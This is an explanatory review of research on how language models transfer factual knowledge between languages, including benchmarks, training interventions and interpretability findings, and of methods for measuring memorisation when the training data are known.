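transfer = pairs right in that language and in the source language / pairs right in the source language

Dividing the overall score by the transfer score gives the model's accuracy in the source language. Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall score of the eight models tested in early 2025. It scored 41.6% overall and 65.0% for transfer, so it answered about 64% of the questions correctly in the source language.

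These averages appear to include the source language itself, because the researchers count 4,608 evaluated examples, which is 384 × 12. A question that a model gets right in its source language therefore counts as one successful transfer out of twelve, so a model that never transferred anything would still score 8.3%. Excluding the source language gives (12 × transfer − 1) / 11. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published scores, and all figures are percentages.

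| Model | Overall | Transfer | Right in source language | Transfer to the other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6 | 65.0 | 64 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 38.8 | 67.0 | 58 | 64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4 | 60.8 | 57 | 57 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7 | 40.3 | 22 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.8 | 23.5 | 12 | 17 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.6 | 17.2 | 9 | 10 |

The correction hardly affects the strong models, but it removes more than a third of OLMo's transfer score.

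Goldman and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help. Its transfer score was 62.3% without help and 64.4% when the prompt suggested using knowledge from other languages. Naming the source language raised it to 70.0%, and adding the article's title raised it to 75.8%. When the prompt included the relevant passage in the source language, the score was 96.0%. The model could read in one language and answer in another, so most of its errors were probably failures to retrieve the fact from its weights, as with the reversal curse.

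A model may have read a fact in a language even if that language's Wikipedia has no article on the subject, so some apparent transfer may be direct learning. For instance, an English film website could mention who dubs Brad Pitt in German. The researchers repeated the test with more popular articles and got similar results, but popular subjects are also more likely to appear on websites in other languages.

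### Separating transfer from general knowledge

A low transfer score can have a cause unrelated to language. Suppose a model gets a fact right in half of its attempts, whatever the language. After a success in German, it will still fail half the time in English, but it would also fail half the time if someone repeated the German question. If a model's success rates, s, ranged evenly from 0 to 1 and were the same in every language, its transfer score would be:

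∫s² ds / ∫s ds = (1/3) / (1/2) ≈ 67%

This model would share everything it knew between languages and still score no higher than GPT-4o did.

Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, propose the Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score to deal with this problem. They ask each question ten times in every language and record the share of correct answers in the source language, s, and the average share in the other languages, t. They then fit the line t = m × s, whose slope m is the HAT score. With a score of 0.8, a model that always answers a question correctly in the source language should be right about 80% of the time in the others.

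Outside the source language, the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model answered 25.4% of ECLeKTic questions correctly, compared with 18.0% for the 20-billion-parameter version. The larger model also had a higher transfer score, 61% compared with 53.5%. But both had a HAT score of about 0.82, so the larger model had learned more facts but did not transfer a greater proportion of them between languages. Goldman and colleagues had found something similar in the Qwen2.5 family, where overall scores kept rising with size but transfer improved little beyond 14 billion parameters.

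Bajpai and colleagues tested twenty models from 2024 to 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, which had the best transfer overall. They compared ECLeKTic with two benchmarks that mainly require reasoning. The table shows median HAT scores for older and newer models, and average scores for languages that do and don't share a script with the source language.

| Benchmark | Older models | Newer models | Same script | Different script |
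|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (MGSMv2) | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Academic questions (MMLU-ProX-Lite) | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Obscure facts (ECLeKTic) | No clear change | No clear change | 0.79 | 0.62 |

The newer models may have seen some of the reasoning questions during training, which would also raise their scores. Even so, there was no comparable improvement for facts.

A change of script also had a clear effect only on factual questions, probably because they often depend on recognising a name, whereas maths problems depend on numbers and common words. In Goldman and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score from Portuguese to Japanese was only 23.5%. Indonesian, which uses the Latin alphabet, did about as well as the European languages that use it, although it is not related to them.

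### Removing facts from the training text

Researchers can be more certain of what a model has read if they control the training text. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, took a small English model with 572 million parameters and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They mixed in some English to limit forgetting. After this, the model could have reached a correct answer in Persian in three ways:

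- by transferring the fact from English;
- by learning it from the Persian text;
- by guessing from a cue, such as a Persian name that suggests an Iranian city.

To isolate transfer, they created SIFT, a set of 500 fact triples, and trained separate models on Persian text from which they had removed those facts to varying degrees. They then checked which of five answers each model assigned the highest probability in a Persian sentence. To make guessing harder, they chose wrong answers that resembled the right one. For a capital city, these included the country's largest other city and the capitals of its neighbours. They also ran an easier version with wrong answers drawn at random from the same relation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in Persian.

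| Persian training text | Similar wrong answers | Random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| Complete | 46.6 | 61.6 |
| Without sentences containing both subject and object | 40.0 | 54.2 |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 32.4 | 42.4 |
| With neutral sentences in place of those naming the subject | 28.0 | 35.2 |
| Without random sentences, but with all the facts | 47.2 | 61.4 |

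A model could still connect Einstein with Princeton through neighbouring sentences after the researchers deleted the sentences that contained both. Of the facts the model missed in English, it got 30.1% right in Persian after this partial deletion, compared with 24.4% after the researchers removed every sentence naming the subject. Deleting a similar amount of text at random did not lower scores, so the smaller amount of text does not explain the lower scores.

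Training on the complete Persian text raised accuracy by 20.6 points over the English-only model. Training on text that never mentioned the subjects raised it by 6.4 points, about a third as much. Comparing individual facts gives better evidence that some transfer took place. The model that had never seen the subjects' names in Persian answered correctly for 39.9% of the facts it knew in English and 24.4% of the others. For the English-only model, the figures were 27.5% and 24.1%.

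However, a failure on this test does not show that the fact itself is tied to English, because a model that has never seen "Einstein" in Persian script has to recognise the name before it can use what it learned in English. The neutral sentences exposed the model to the names without the facts, but this lowered the scores further. Oji and colleagues suggest that the repetitive sentences may have weakened the link to the English knowledge or damaged the model in other ways.

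Transfer was also better for subjects common in the English text. With similar wrong answers and no Persian mentions, facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions transferred at close to the rate expected from guessing, while the transfer score was 46–51% for subjects with 100,000 to 10 million. This affected facts about Persian culture most, because the typical Persian-related subject had only 284 English mentions, compared with about 196,000 for the general subjects.

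The choice of wrong answers also affected the results. With random alternatives, the same model seemed to transfer Persian-related facts better than general ones, at 55.2% compared with 48.7%. With similar alternatives, the figures were 25.0% for Persian-related facts and 41.5% for general ones. Guesses based on Persian names had raised scores on the easier test.

The experiment covers only one pair of languages, which use different scripts, and its models are tiny by current standards. It gives good evidence that direct learning can look like transfer, but a poor estimate of how much a large model transfers between languages.

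### Facts newer than the model

Another way to rule out earlier exposure is to teach a model about recent events. Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2025) built *LiveCLKTBench* from films, songs and sports results that appeared at least six months after a model's training data ended, and discarded any the model could already describe. They trained six small open models on documents in one of five languages, then asked multiple-choice questions in the others.

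The average transfer score ranged from 56.7% for OLMo 2 7B to 74.7% for Qwen2.5 7B. On ECLeKTic, the same two models had scored only 17.2% and 23.5%. Some of the difference comes from guessing, since each question had four options. *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (2024) uses a correction for this:

adjusted transfer = (transfer − chance) / (1 − chance)

After correcting for the 25% chance of guessing correctly, the scores fall to about 42% and 66%, still far above the ECLeKTic results. The multiple-choice format probably also helps because the model doesn't have to produce a name in another language. Some questions may be easier to guess than one in four. For example, one asks about the recurring theme of a song's lyrics and includes "love and longing" among the options.

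Sports results were the hardest to transfer, with adjusted scores of about 30% for OLMo and 52% for Qwen. Transfer was also weaker for Japanese and Mandarin than for English, French and Spanish, and often weaker from English to Japanese than from Japanese to English. The direction should matter much less if a model stored each fact once and could retrieve it equally well in both languages.

### Answering through another language

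If a model can retrieve a fact more easily in its source language, switching languages before answering may help. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, tried this on ECLeKTic without giving the model any new information. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Method | Final answer correct | At least one attempt correct |
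|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 38.4 | – |
| Reason in the question's language | 44.6 | – |
| Translate into English first | 47.6 | – |
| Use the source language, named in the prompt | 51.0 | – |
| Work out where the fact comes from and choose a language | 53.1 | – |
| Thirteen attempts in the question's language | 50.6 | 71.6 |
| Thirteen attempts in languages the model chooses | 59.3 | 81.7 |

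Choosing the language to reason in worked better than always reasoning in English. In one example, the model had to say in Italian where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz had studied. When it reasoned in English, it named the University of Buenos Aires, a plausible guess. When it reasoned in Spanish, it correctly named the National University of La Plata.

In another example, one question, in Japanese, was which company had built a district called Preconsa. The model misread the name as "Prikon" when reasoning in English and found nothing. When it reasoned in Spanish, it recovered the original spelling and answered "Preconsa". Switching languages may have helped mainly with the name, since the name nearly gives away the answer.

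The method also raised single-attempt accuracy from 54.6% to 70.4% on facts that had Wikipedia articles in all the languages tested. A model can therefore have trouble retrieving a fact even when its training data probably included it in the language of the question.

The 81.7% figure includes lucky guesses. Given thirteen attempts in the question's own language, the model answered 71.6% of questions correctly at least once, so most of the increase over a single attempt came from repetition. Changing languages added about 10 points. The model had trouble picking the right answer from its attempts, which explains the gap between 81.7% and 59.3%.

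Having the model answer in several languages within one reply did not help. In 99% of such replies, it kept the answer it had given in the first language, so the attempts have to be made in separate replies.

### Training for consistency

Developers could instead train a model to give the same correct answer in every language. von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, compared four ways of doing this, using about 59,000 facts in twelve languages:

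- **Separate training:** the model practises the correct answer in each language independently.
- **Matching probabilities (DCO):** training brings the model's probabilities for the possible answers closer together across languages.
- **English as reference (CM-Align):** training moves the other languages towards the model's English answers.
- **Shared reward (GRPO):** the model earns a point for each language it gets right, loses half a point for an answer that is not among the options, and earns a bonus point if all twelve are right.

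They applied these methods to OLMo 2 7B, trained mainly on English text, and Qwen2.5 7B, trained on a more multilingual mix. The table shows, as percentages, how often a model chose the right option in all twelve languages and how often it was right on a separate test without options.

| Training | OLMo, right in all 12 | Qwen, right in all 12 | OLMo, without options | Qwen, without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
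| None | 1.7 | 5.3 | 24.6 | 47.7 |
| Separate training | 1.8 | 8.7 | 25.9 | 50.5 |
| Matching probabilities | 6.4 | 11.8 | 30.9 | 47.1 |
| English as reference | 4.3 | 6.9 | 36.4 | 53.3 |
| Shared reward | 1.9 | 7.7 | 33.0 | 57.1 |

Matching probabilities made the models most consistent when the prompt included answer options, but it did not help Qwen answer without them. Without options, the shared reward worked best for Qwen, while using English as a reference worked best for OLMo. In every case, the models still answered wrongly in one or more languages for at least 88% of the facts.

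Further training on translated TED talks reduced accuracy on questions without answer options by 7.5 points for OLMo and 8.8 for Qwen, even though the talks covered the same content in several languages.

von Rad and colleagues conclude that inconsistency comes more from unreliable access than from missing knowledge. Their best evidence is a Spanish question whose answer was London. The later layers of OLMo ranked the English word "London" highly but the Spanish "Londres" poorly, so the model seemed to have retrieved the right city and failed to write its Spanish name. After training with the shared reward, "Londres" overtook "London".

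The same training raised OLMo's accuracy on questions without options from 13.3% to 19.2% in languages the training did not include. Part of this gain must have come from the model getting better at answering such questions in general, rather than from better transfer, because accuracy also rose in English, by about 11 points, compared with 9 in Japanese and 5 in Chinese.

### Is the problem choosing an answer?

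A model that can produce the right answer may still give another. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) repeatedly sampled four models' answers to questions with several valid answers, such as the nationality of someone with two citizenships. The mix of answers depended on the language of the question. By a standard measure, the difference between languages was about three times as large for people's occupations as for capital cities.

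Manev then tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions with the mix of answers it normally gave in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. The three methods were instructing the model to answer from the perspective of a speaker of that language, steering its activations, and light fine-tuning. Each brought the answers closer to the target in at least eight of nine comparisons, though many of the improvements were not statistically significant. Steering needed different settings for each language and risked damaging other knowledge, so Manev judges the simple instruction the best method overall.

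Manev concludes that cross-lingual inconsistency is "at least partly a selection problem". This explanation is convincing for questions with two valid answers, because an instruction was enough to shift the model from one to the other. It is less convincing for ECLeKTic, where each question has one right answer and the model may never produce it. SIFT's results for rare subjects also suggest that some facts don't reach the other language strongly enough for the model to select them.

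### When sources in different languages disagree

Selection has a larger effect when a model reads conflicting sources. In *Where's Waldo?* (2026), Ki, Zhang and colleagues gave eight models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. They used only facts newer than a model's training data that the model could not give without the articles.

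When only the non-English article contained the answer, the five larger models usually found it regardless of the question's language. The three small open models found it 12–18 percentage points less often when the question was in English.

The researchers then altered the English article to contradict the other one. On average, the models gave the non-English article's version 55.7 percentage points more often when asked in that article's language than when asked in English. A gap also appeared when the researchers swapped the two versions. In that test, it was 56.1 points for GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model included.

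In this experiment, the model had both versions of a fact in its context each time, and the language of the question largely determined which one it repeated. Different answers in two languages therefore don't prove that the model has stored two versions of a fact.

Fine-tuning reduced the gap in the three small models from about 60 points to less than 5, while switching off eight attention heads reduced it by only about 5 points. But the fine-tuning rewarded the original version of each fact, which the researchers could identify because they had written the false one. When nobody knows which source is right, a model could answer consistently and still be wrong, and it would be more useful for it to report that the sources disagree.

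## Do different languages share the same internal concepts?

Language models often learn a fact in one language but fail to recall it in another, yet researchers who look inside the models keep finding concepts that several languages share. Here, a concept is whatever in the activations represents an idea, such as smallness, regardless of the word for it. Both findings can be true, because a model can share a concept across languages without sharing every fact related to it.

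### Features and patches

Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by building a substitute for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The substitute, a cross-layer transcoder, learned to reproduce the output of Claude's perceptron layers using 30 million artificial neurons called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something people can name.

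For each prompt, the researchers drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly features influence each other and the final word. They then removed the weak links and grouped features with related meanings. The graph is only a hypothesis about Claude, because the substitute model is imperfect and reuses Claude's attention patterns without explaining them. The researchers found a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. To test an explanation, they strengthened or suppressed features in Claude itself and checked whether the answer changed as predicted.

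Activation patching doesn't require a substitute model. Researchers can copy activations from a prompt in one language into the model's run on a prompt in another. If the answer changes to the first prompt's concept but stays in the second prompt's language, the copied activations carried the concept in a form the model can use in the second language.

### The opposite of "small"

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese, asking for the opposite of "small". The three graphs had a similar structure:

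1. Early features respond to one particular language. Some piece together words that the tokenizer has split, such as the French "contraire", and others track which language the text is in.
2. Features that respond in many languages represent smallness and the request for an opposite. Together they activate features for largeness.
3. The features that track the language combine with those for largeness to produce the right word in English, French or Chinese.

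Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three simplified graphs. Part of the second step works by changing what the attention heads attend to, which the graphs can't show.

The researchers tested this account by replacing one part at a time.

| Part | Replacement | Claude's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Synonym instead of opposite | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
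| Operand | "Hot" instead of "small" | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | Another language's features | The opposite of "small" in the other language |

For the first two swaps, the replacement features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. This would be surprising if each language had its own mechanism for finding opposites. The synonym features took effect only at about four times their usual strength, so the synonym swap shows what these features can do but not how strongly they normally act.

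The researchers measured how common such sharing is by comparing the features that responded to paragraphs and to their translations. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If each version activates 100 features and 50 are the same, the overlap is 50/150, or 33%. Overlap was highest in the middle layers. Anthropic reports that it was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, with an especially clear increase between Chinese and the two European languages. With only two models, we can't tell whether size or training data made the difference.

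However, Lindsey and colleagues describe English as Claude's default output, because the features for largeness pushed directly towards the English word, while the French and Chinese words relied more on additional features for producing a word in that language.

### Does one language have to dominate?

If English is the default, the shared features might simply be English ones. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the training text, and one more model had no English at all. They scored each feature by how evenly it responded across the five languages:

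H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

Each p is the share of the passages activating the feature that are in one language. A feature that responds equally often in all five languages scores 1, one that responds only in French scores 0, and one split evenly between French and German scores 0.43.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The model without English showed the same pattern, so shared features do not require English. Four-layer models did not show this pattern.

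The model decoded into a particular language mainly in its last layers, where a few features were active on 50–100% of the tokens in one language. Suppressing these features and adding those of another language moved the translated word far up the model's ranking, but ranking it first usually required further changes.

Even models trained on equal amounts of each language did better in English. To find out why, Harrasse and colleagues trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German. The biggest changes were in the late layers, where features that produce words in the chosen language became stronger. The tokenizer also favoured English, even though it was built from equal amounts of each language. It split many Arabic words into small fragments, so the first few layers had to reassemble the words before doing much else.

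Harrasse and colleagues call the shared space a property of the architecture. That claim goes further than their evidence, because they trained every model on several languages.

### How shared concepts develop

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, followed shared concepts through the training of EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model for mainly European languages. They illustrate their method, cross-lingual concept patching, with mills and skirts:

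1. The model translates the word for "mill" from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian. The researchers record the activations at the end of the original word and average them.
2. They ask the model to translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French.
3. From a chosen layer onwards, they replace the activations for "skirt" with the average for "mill".
4. If the model writes "moulin", the French word for "mill", the patch has changed the concept without changing the output language.

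They applied this to 256 pairs of concepts at 26 points in training, with English, Russian or Chinese as the output language. From early in training, patched translations were about as accurate as ordinary ones, or more accurate, for most language pairs. Patches averaged over other languages worked nearly as well as patches from English alone, and sometimes better. The model therefore doesn't seem to have built English concepts first and connected the other languages much later. However, EuroLLM's full training used 4 trillion tokens, so even an early point in training can come after the model has seen a lot of text.

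Patching sometimes raised the model's translation score, but when Körner and colleagues read the answers, they found explanations other than better translation. The French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado, and the dataset listed only "attorney" as correct. Averaging over languages that have different words for the two removed the avocado meaning, so the model's score rose without any improvement in its French. In other cases, patching stopped the model from copying a word that looks English, such as the French "tour", which means "tower".

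Other scores were too low. The model got no credit for translating "femme" as "woman", because the dataset's answer was "wife". Many wrong answers were also close in meaning to the correct one, such as "drink" for "liquor". Exact answers became more common in the last tenth of training, which included more text aligned across several languages.

### Models trained separately

Similar concepts can develop even in models that have no training in common. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, an August study, compared small models that had each read only one language. They gave two models translations of the same sentences, recorded the activations as X and Y, and looked for the rotation W that best maps one onto the other:

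minimise ‖XW − Y‖², with WᵀW = I

The condition on W allows it to turn or reflect the space but not stretch it. Suppose one model represents "cat" as (3, 0) and "dog" as (3, 1), while another represents them as (0, 3) and (−1, 3). A quarter turn maps the first pair exactly onto the second, even though the numbers look unrelated.

After rotation, the nearest sentence in the second model was the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without rotation. The researchers used the same rotations to patch an English model's activations for one country into a German model as it processed a question about another country's capital. This raised the probability of the capital that matched the English model's country in 85% of cases. Activations from the German model itself succeeded 98% of the time, random activations about half the time, and unrotated English activations less than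 half the time.

Zhou and colleagues describe the patch as flipping the German model's prediction, but their measure required only that the new capital become more probable, so the model may still have given another city a higher probability. The result does show that the rotated activations carried usable information about the country, so a similar arrangement of concepts does not prove that two languages share any weights.

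### English and Mandarin

Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, found in October that sharing varies greatly between models. They grouped activations from English and Mandarin text into clusters and treated each cluster as a concept. For each sentence and its translation, they calculated how far the two were spread over the same clusters:

shared mass = Σ min(English share, Mandarin share)

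If a cluster accounts for 30% of the English sentence and 20% of the Mandarin one, it contributes 0.2. Unrelated sentences also share some clusters, for punctuation or grammar, so the difference between translations and unrelated sentences is more informative.

| Model | Translations | Unrelated sentences | Average difference | Largest difference in a layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
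| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.024 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.049 | 0.119 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.244 | 0.201 | 0.043 | 0.101 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.039 | 0.082 |

GPT-2's result is unsurprising, because the model was trained mostly on English text and saw little Mandarin to connect with it. But the result counts against Harrasse and colleagues' claim about architecture, since their models with shared features had a GPT-2 design. The Qwen results show that a larger model does not always share more between languages.

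This finding is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' rotation. Specht's test counts two languages as sharing a concept only if their activations fall in the same cluster, so it would count a perfectly matching arrangement elsewhere in the space as no sharing. The clusters also typically left out more than half of the tokens, and the researchers did not test whether the models use the clusters.

### Where a fact can get lost

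Training text in every language contains many examples of "small" and "large". A question about where an obscure lawyer studied also uses common concepts, such as a university, but to answer it the model must have learned which university that lawyer attended. A shared concept of universities does not supply that fact. Similarly, a model with a shared concept of "capital" may still be unable to recall a particular country's capital in a second language.

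Even if the model has learned the link in one language, it can fail in another at three points.

| Step | Example of a failure | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the name | Reading "Preconsa" as "Prikon" | Indirect |
| Retrieving the attribute | Never arriving at "Buddhism" for Thailand's religion | Strengthening recall repairs some errors |
| Converting it to the output language | Finding "London" but not writing "Londres" | Several interventions |

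In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested the last two steps in Llama 3.2 3B with 2,862 facts in six languages. They used the logit lens, which turns the activations at a middle layer into word probabilities as if the model stopped there. When the model correctly answered a question in a language other than English, the English answer was typically the most probable word around layer 21, and the answer in the question's language became more probable in the last layers.

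In 21.7% of the errors, the right English answer appeared but the model did not convert it. The model could often translate the same words when asked, so the researchers calculated the average difference between its activations for translation requests and for factual questions. Adding this difference at layer 21 raised the rate of successful conversion from 39.6% to 67.7%.

In the other 78.3% of errors, the correct English answer never ranked first. A second addition, derived from prompts with worked examples, strengthened the recall step. Together, the two additions raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points. The model must have had some usable knowledge of the facts they recovered, but the 78.3% may also include facts it had never learned and names it did not recognise.

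Other interventions support the conversion step. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) locate the switch to a particular language in the final layers, and they improved accuracy and consistency by adding a shortcut past those layers. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes switching off 25 attention heads that matter for producing German in Qwen2.5 7B. On one maths problem with two statements to judge, the model still judged both correctly but then produced repetitive nonsense.

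How often conversion causes failures depends on the task. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) tested word translation and found that conversion caused most failures for 78% of language pairs in Llama 3.1. That is far more than in Lu and colleagues' experiment, probably because translating a word does not require the model to recall a separate fact about it.

The evidence that models fail to recognise names is less direct. Oji and colleagues removed names from Persian training text, but this also removed the surrounding facts. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) tests names separately by asking a model to translate the subject and the answer of each fact. A causal test could patch the activations for an English name into a Persian question. If the model then answered correctly, the problem would have been a failure to recognise the Persian name.

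### One representation or several?

Patching gives good evidence that a multilingual model represents many common concepts in one form. Körner and colleagues averaged activations from several languages and successfully patched the result into another language without rotating it. If each language had its own rotated version of the concepts, the average should have been close to meaningless. Unrotated patches between separately trained models did fail. Grammar seems to be partly shared too, since *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that interventions on grammatical mechanisms carry over between languages.

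The part shared across languages may be a small fraction of the activations. *Beyond Language* (Yuan and Su, 2026) compared 18 reasoning concepts expressed in three languages, as well as in code, mathematical notation and structured steps. In all five models tested, the form of the text shaped the activations more than the concept did. Copying all the activations at the last token of an English prompt into a Chinese one kept only 27–50% of the model's ten most likely next words, averaged over the layers tested.

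A shared form also does not mean that the model stores each fact once. Separate weights for English and German could both lead to the same representation of London. von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, tested this in bilingual models with a billion parameters. For facts that a model answered correctly in both languages, they found the 100 neurons most important to the answer in each language. They then switched off each set and measured the damage to the answer in one of the languages:

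sharing = (damage from the other language's neurons − control) / (damage from its own neurons − control)

Each control is the damage from switching off neurons for a different fact. Suppose switching off a language's own neurons for a fact lowers the log-probability of the answer by 8, switching off the other language's neurons lowers it by 6, and both controls lower it by 4. Sharing is then (6 − 4)/(8 − 4), or 0.5.

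Sharing with English was 0.51–0.61 for German, 0.34–0.56 for French and 0.10–0.33 for Arabic, depending on the tokenizer. The models therefore used some of the same neurons to store or retrieve these facts in both languages, with less overlap when the scripts differed. Tokenizers that gave the second language more vocabulary made the two languages' activations more similar, but did not increase how much training on English helped the model predict text in the other language. That measure covers text in general, so particular facts may still have transferred better.

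Editing gives similar results. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) changed facts in Llama 3.1 8B using only English statements. With the most successful method on one dataset, the new answer became more probable than the old one for 97% of facts in English, 90% in German, 59% in Hindi, 58% in Chinese and 54% in Urdu.

They divided the shortfall at the edited layer into two parts:

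(gap / size of the English change)² = (γ − α)² + s²

Here α is how much of the English change reaches the other language, γ is how much that language needs in the same direction, and s is how much it needs at right angles to it. If α is 0.4, γ is 0.5 and s is 0.9, the squared gap is 0.01 + 0.81. If α equalled γ, only the 0.01 would disappear, leaving a squared gap of 0.81.

In the real model, α peaked at about 0.4 for German and stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu, and most of the gap came from s. This is evidence against a single shared record at the edited layers. The model could still have one elsewhere, because a method can edit a fact in a place where the model does not store it. Verma and colleagues also trained the model to make its middle-to-late layers more similar across languages. The English changes then reached the other languages much better, but the edited facts transferred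 only somewhat better, because different languages still required changes in different directions.

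## How is memorisation measured when the training data are known?

Researchers need the training text to investigate whether a model is repeating it, because finding the weights behind an answer does not show this. The developers of some open models, such as OLMo and Pythia, publish their training text. But finding an answer in the text does not prove that the model memorised it. The model may calculate 3 × 7 even if the text contains "3 × 7 = 21" thousands of times.

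Researchers have therefore proposed several ways to measure memorisation, which can give opposite verdicts on the same answer.

### Extraction

The simplest measure is the usual test for verbatim memorisation, in which a model has to continue a training passage. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, split each passage into a prefix, p, and a continuation, s. They call s extractable if:

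f(p) = s

Here f(p) is the model's output after p when it always picks the most probable next token. If the training text contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable.

They tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models, on passages from its training text, a collection called the Pile. The largest model, with 6 billion weights, reproduced the next 50 tokens for 33% of passages when given a 50-token prefix and for 65% when given a 450-token prefix. They deliberately included many repeated passages in the sample, so both figures are too high for the Pile as a whole. The higher rate with the longer prefix shows that a short prompt can miss text the model has memorised. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) describes how adding text around the prefix can make a model reproduce a continuation that it did not produce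 from the prefix alone, or stop it from reproducing one that it did.

Extraction also depends on how the program picks tokens. If a model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 90%, taking the top token at each step reproduces the passage every time, while random sampling reproduces it about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰).

The test misses facts that a model knows but states in other words. It also counts text as memorised when any good model could predict it. Carlini and colleagues checked for this second problem by testing GPT-2, which was trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the Pile passages, mostly number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Most of GPT-Neo's completions therefore depended on its own training text.

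In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found 50-token sequences that a model could complete, deleted every exact copy from the training text and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete about 40% of the sequences. When they also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Most of the 40% was therefore due to near-copies, with little due to generalisation, such as continuing a counting pattern. The result also shows how hard it is to say whether a passage was "in" the training data, because the answer depends on how much overlap counts.

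### Comparing models with and without the text

Counterfactual memorisation measures the difference that one document makes. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a document x as:

mem(x) = average score on x of models trained with x − average score on x of models trained without x

A model's accuracy on a document is the share of the document's tokens that it predicts correctly from the preceding text. The document's memorisation is the accuracy of models trained with it minus the accuracy of models trained without it. If models trained with a news report predict 80% of its tokens and models trained without it predict 45%, the report's memorisation is 0.35. A counting sequence that both groups predict perfectly has a memorisation of 0.

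The cleanest definition of memorisation compares models trained with and without a document, because this directly measures what the document contributed. The comparison requires many models, since chance differences between training runs can be larger than the effect of one document. For each of three collections of text, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about 2 million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 of the 400 models. The ranking of documents by how much they were memorised became fairly stable with about 100 to 200 models. Training that many versions of a large commercial model would take too much computation to be feasible.

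Among the news articles, an unusual report written in capital letters scored 0.65. A stock-market article generated from a template scored 0.04, because many other articles in the collection were almost identical. For articles with near-duplicates, memorisation fell as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. By contrast, passages are easier to extract when they are repeated.

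The two tests give different results because they measure different things. If a thousand documents contain the fact that Paris is in France, removing one barely changes the model's answers, so the counterfactual score is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to separate common knowledge from the details of a single text. But the model has still memorised where Paris is, in the everyday sense of the word. To measure this kind of memorisation, researchers have to remove every statement of the fact, as Oji and colleagues tried to do with Persian text.

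### A cheaper test for common phrases

A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because it remembers a particular sentence, or because "John Doe" is a common placeholder name. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, proposed a way to tell the difference without training more models. They count a continuation as memorised if it meets two conditions:

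P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

P(s | p) is the probability of the continuation after its own prefix, and P(s) is its average probability after passages drawn at random from the training text. The researchers choose the thresholds m and n. If "John Doe" has a probability of 2% after the murder sentence and an average of 1% after other passages, the ratio is only 2, so the name is just common. If an obscure name has a probability of 2% after its own prefix and an average of 0.001% after other passages, the ratio is 2,000, which suggests that the model has memorised the link.

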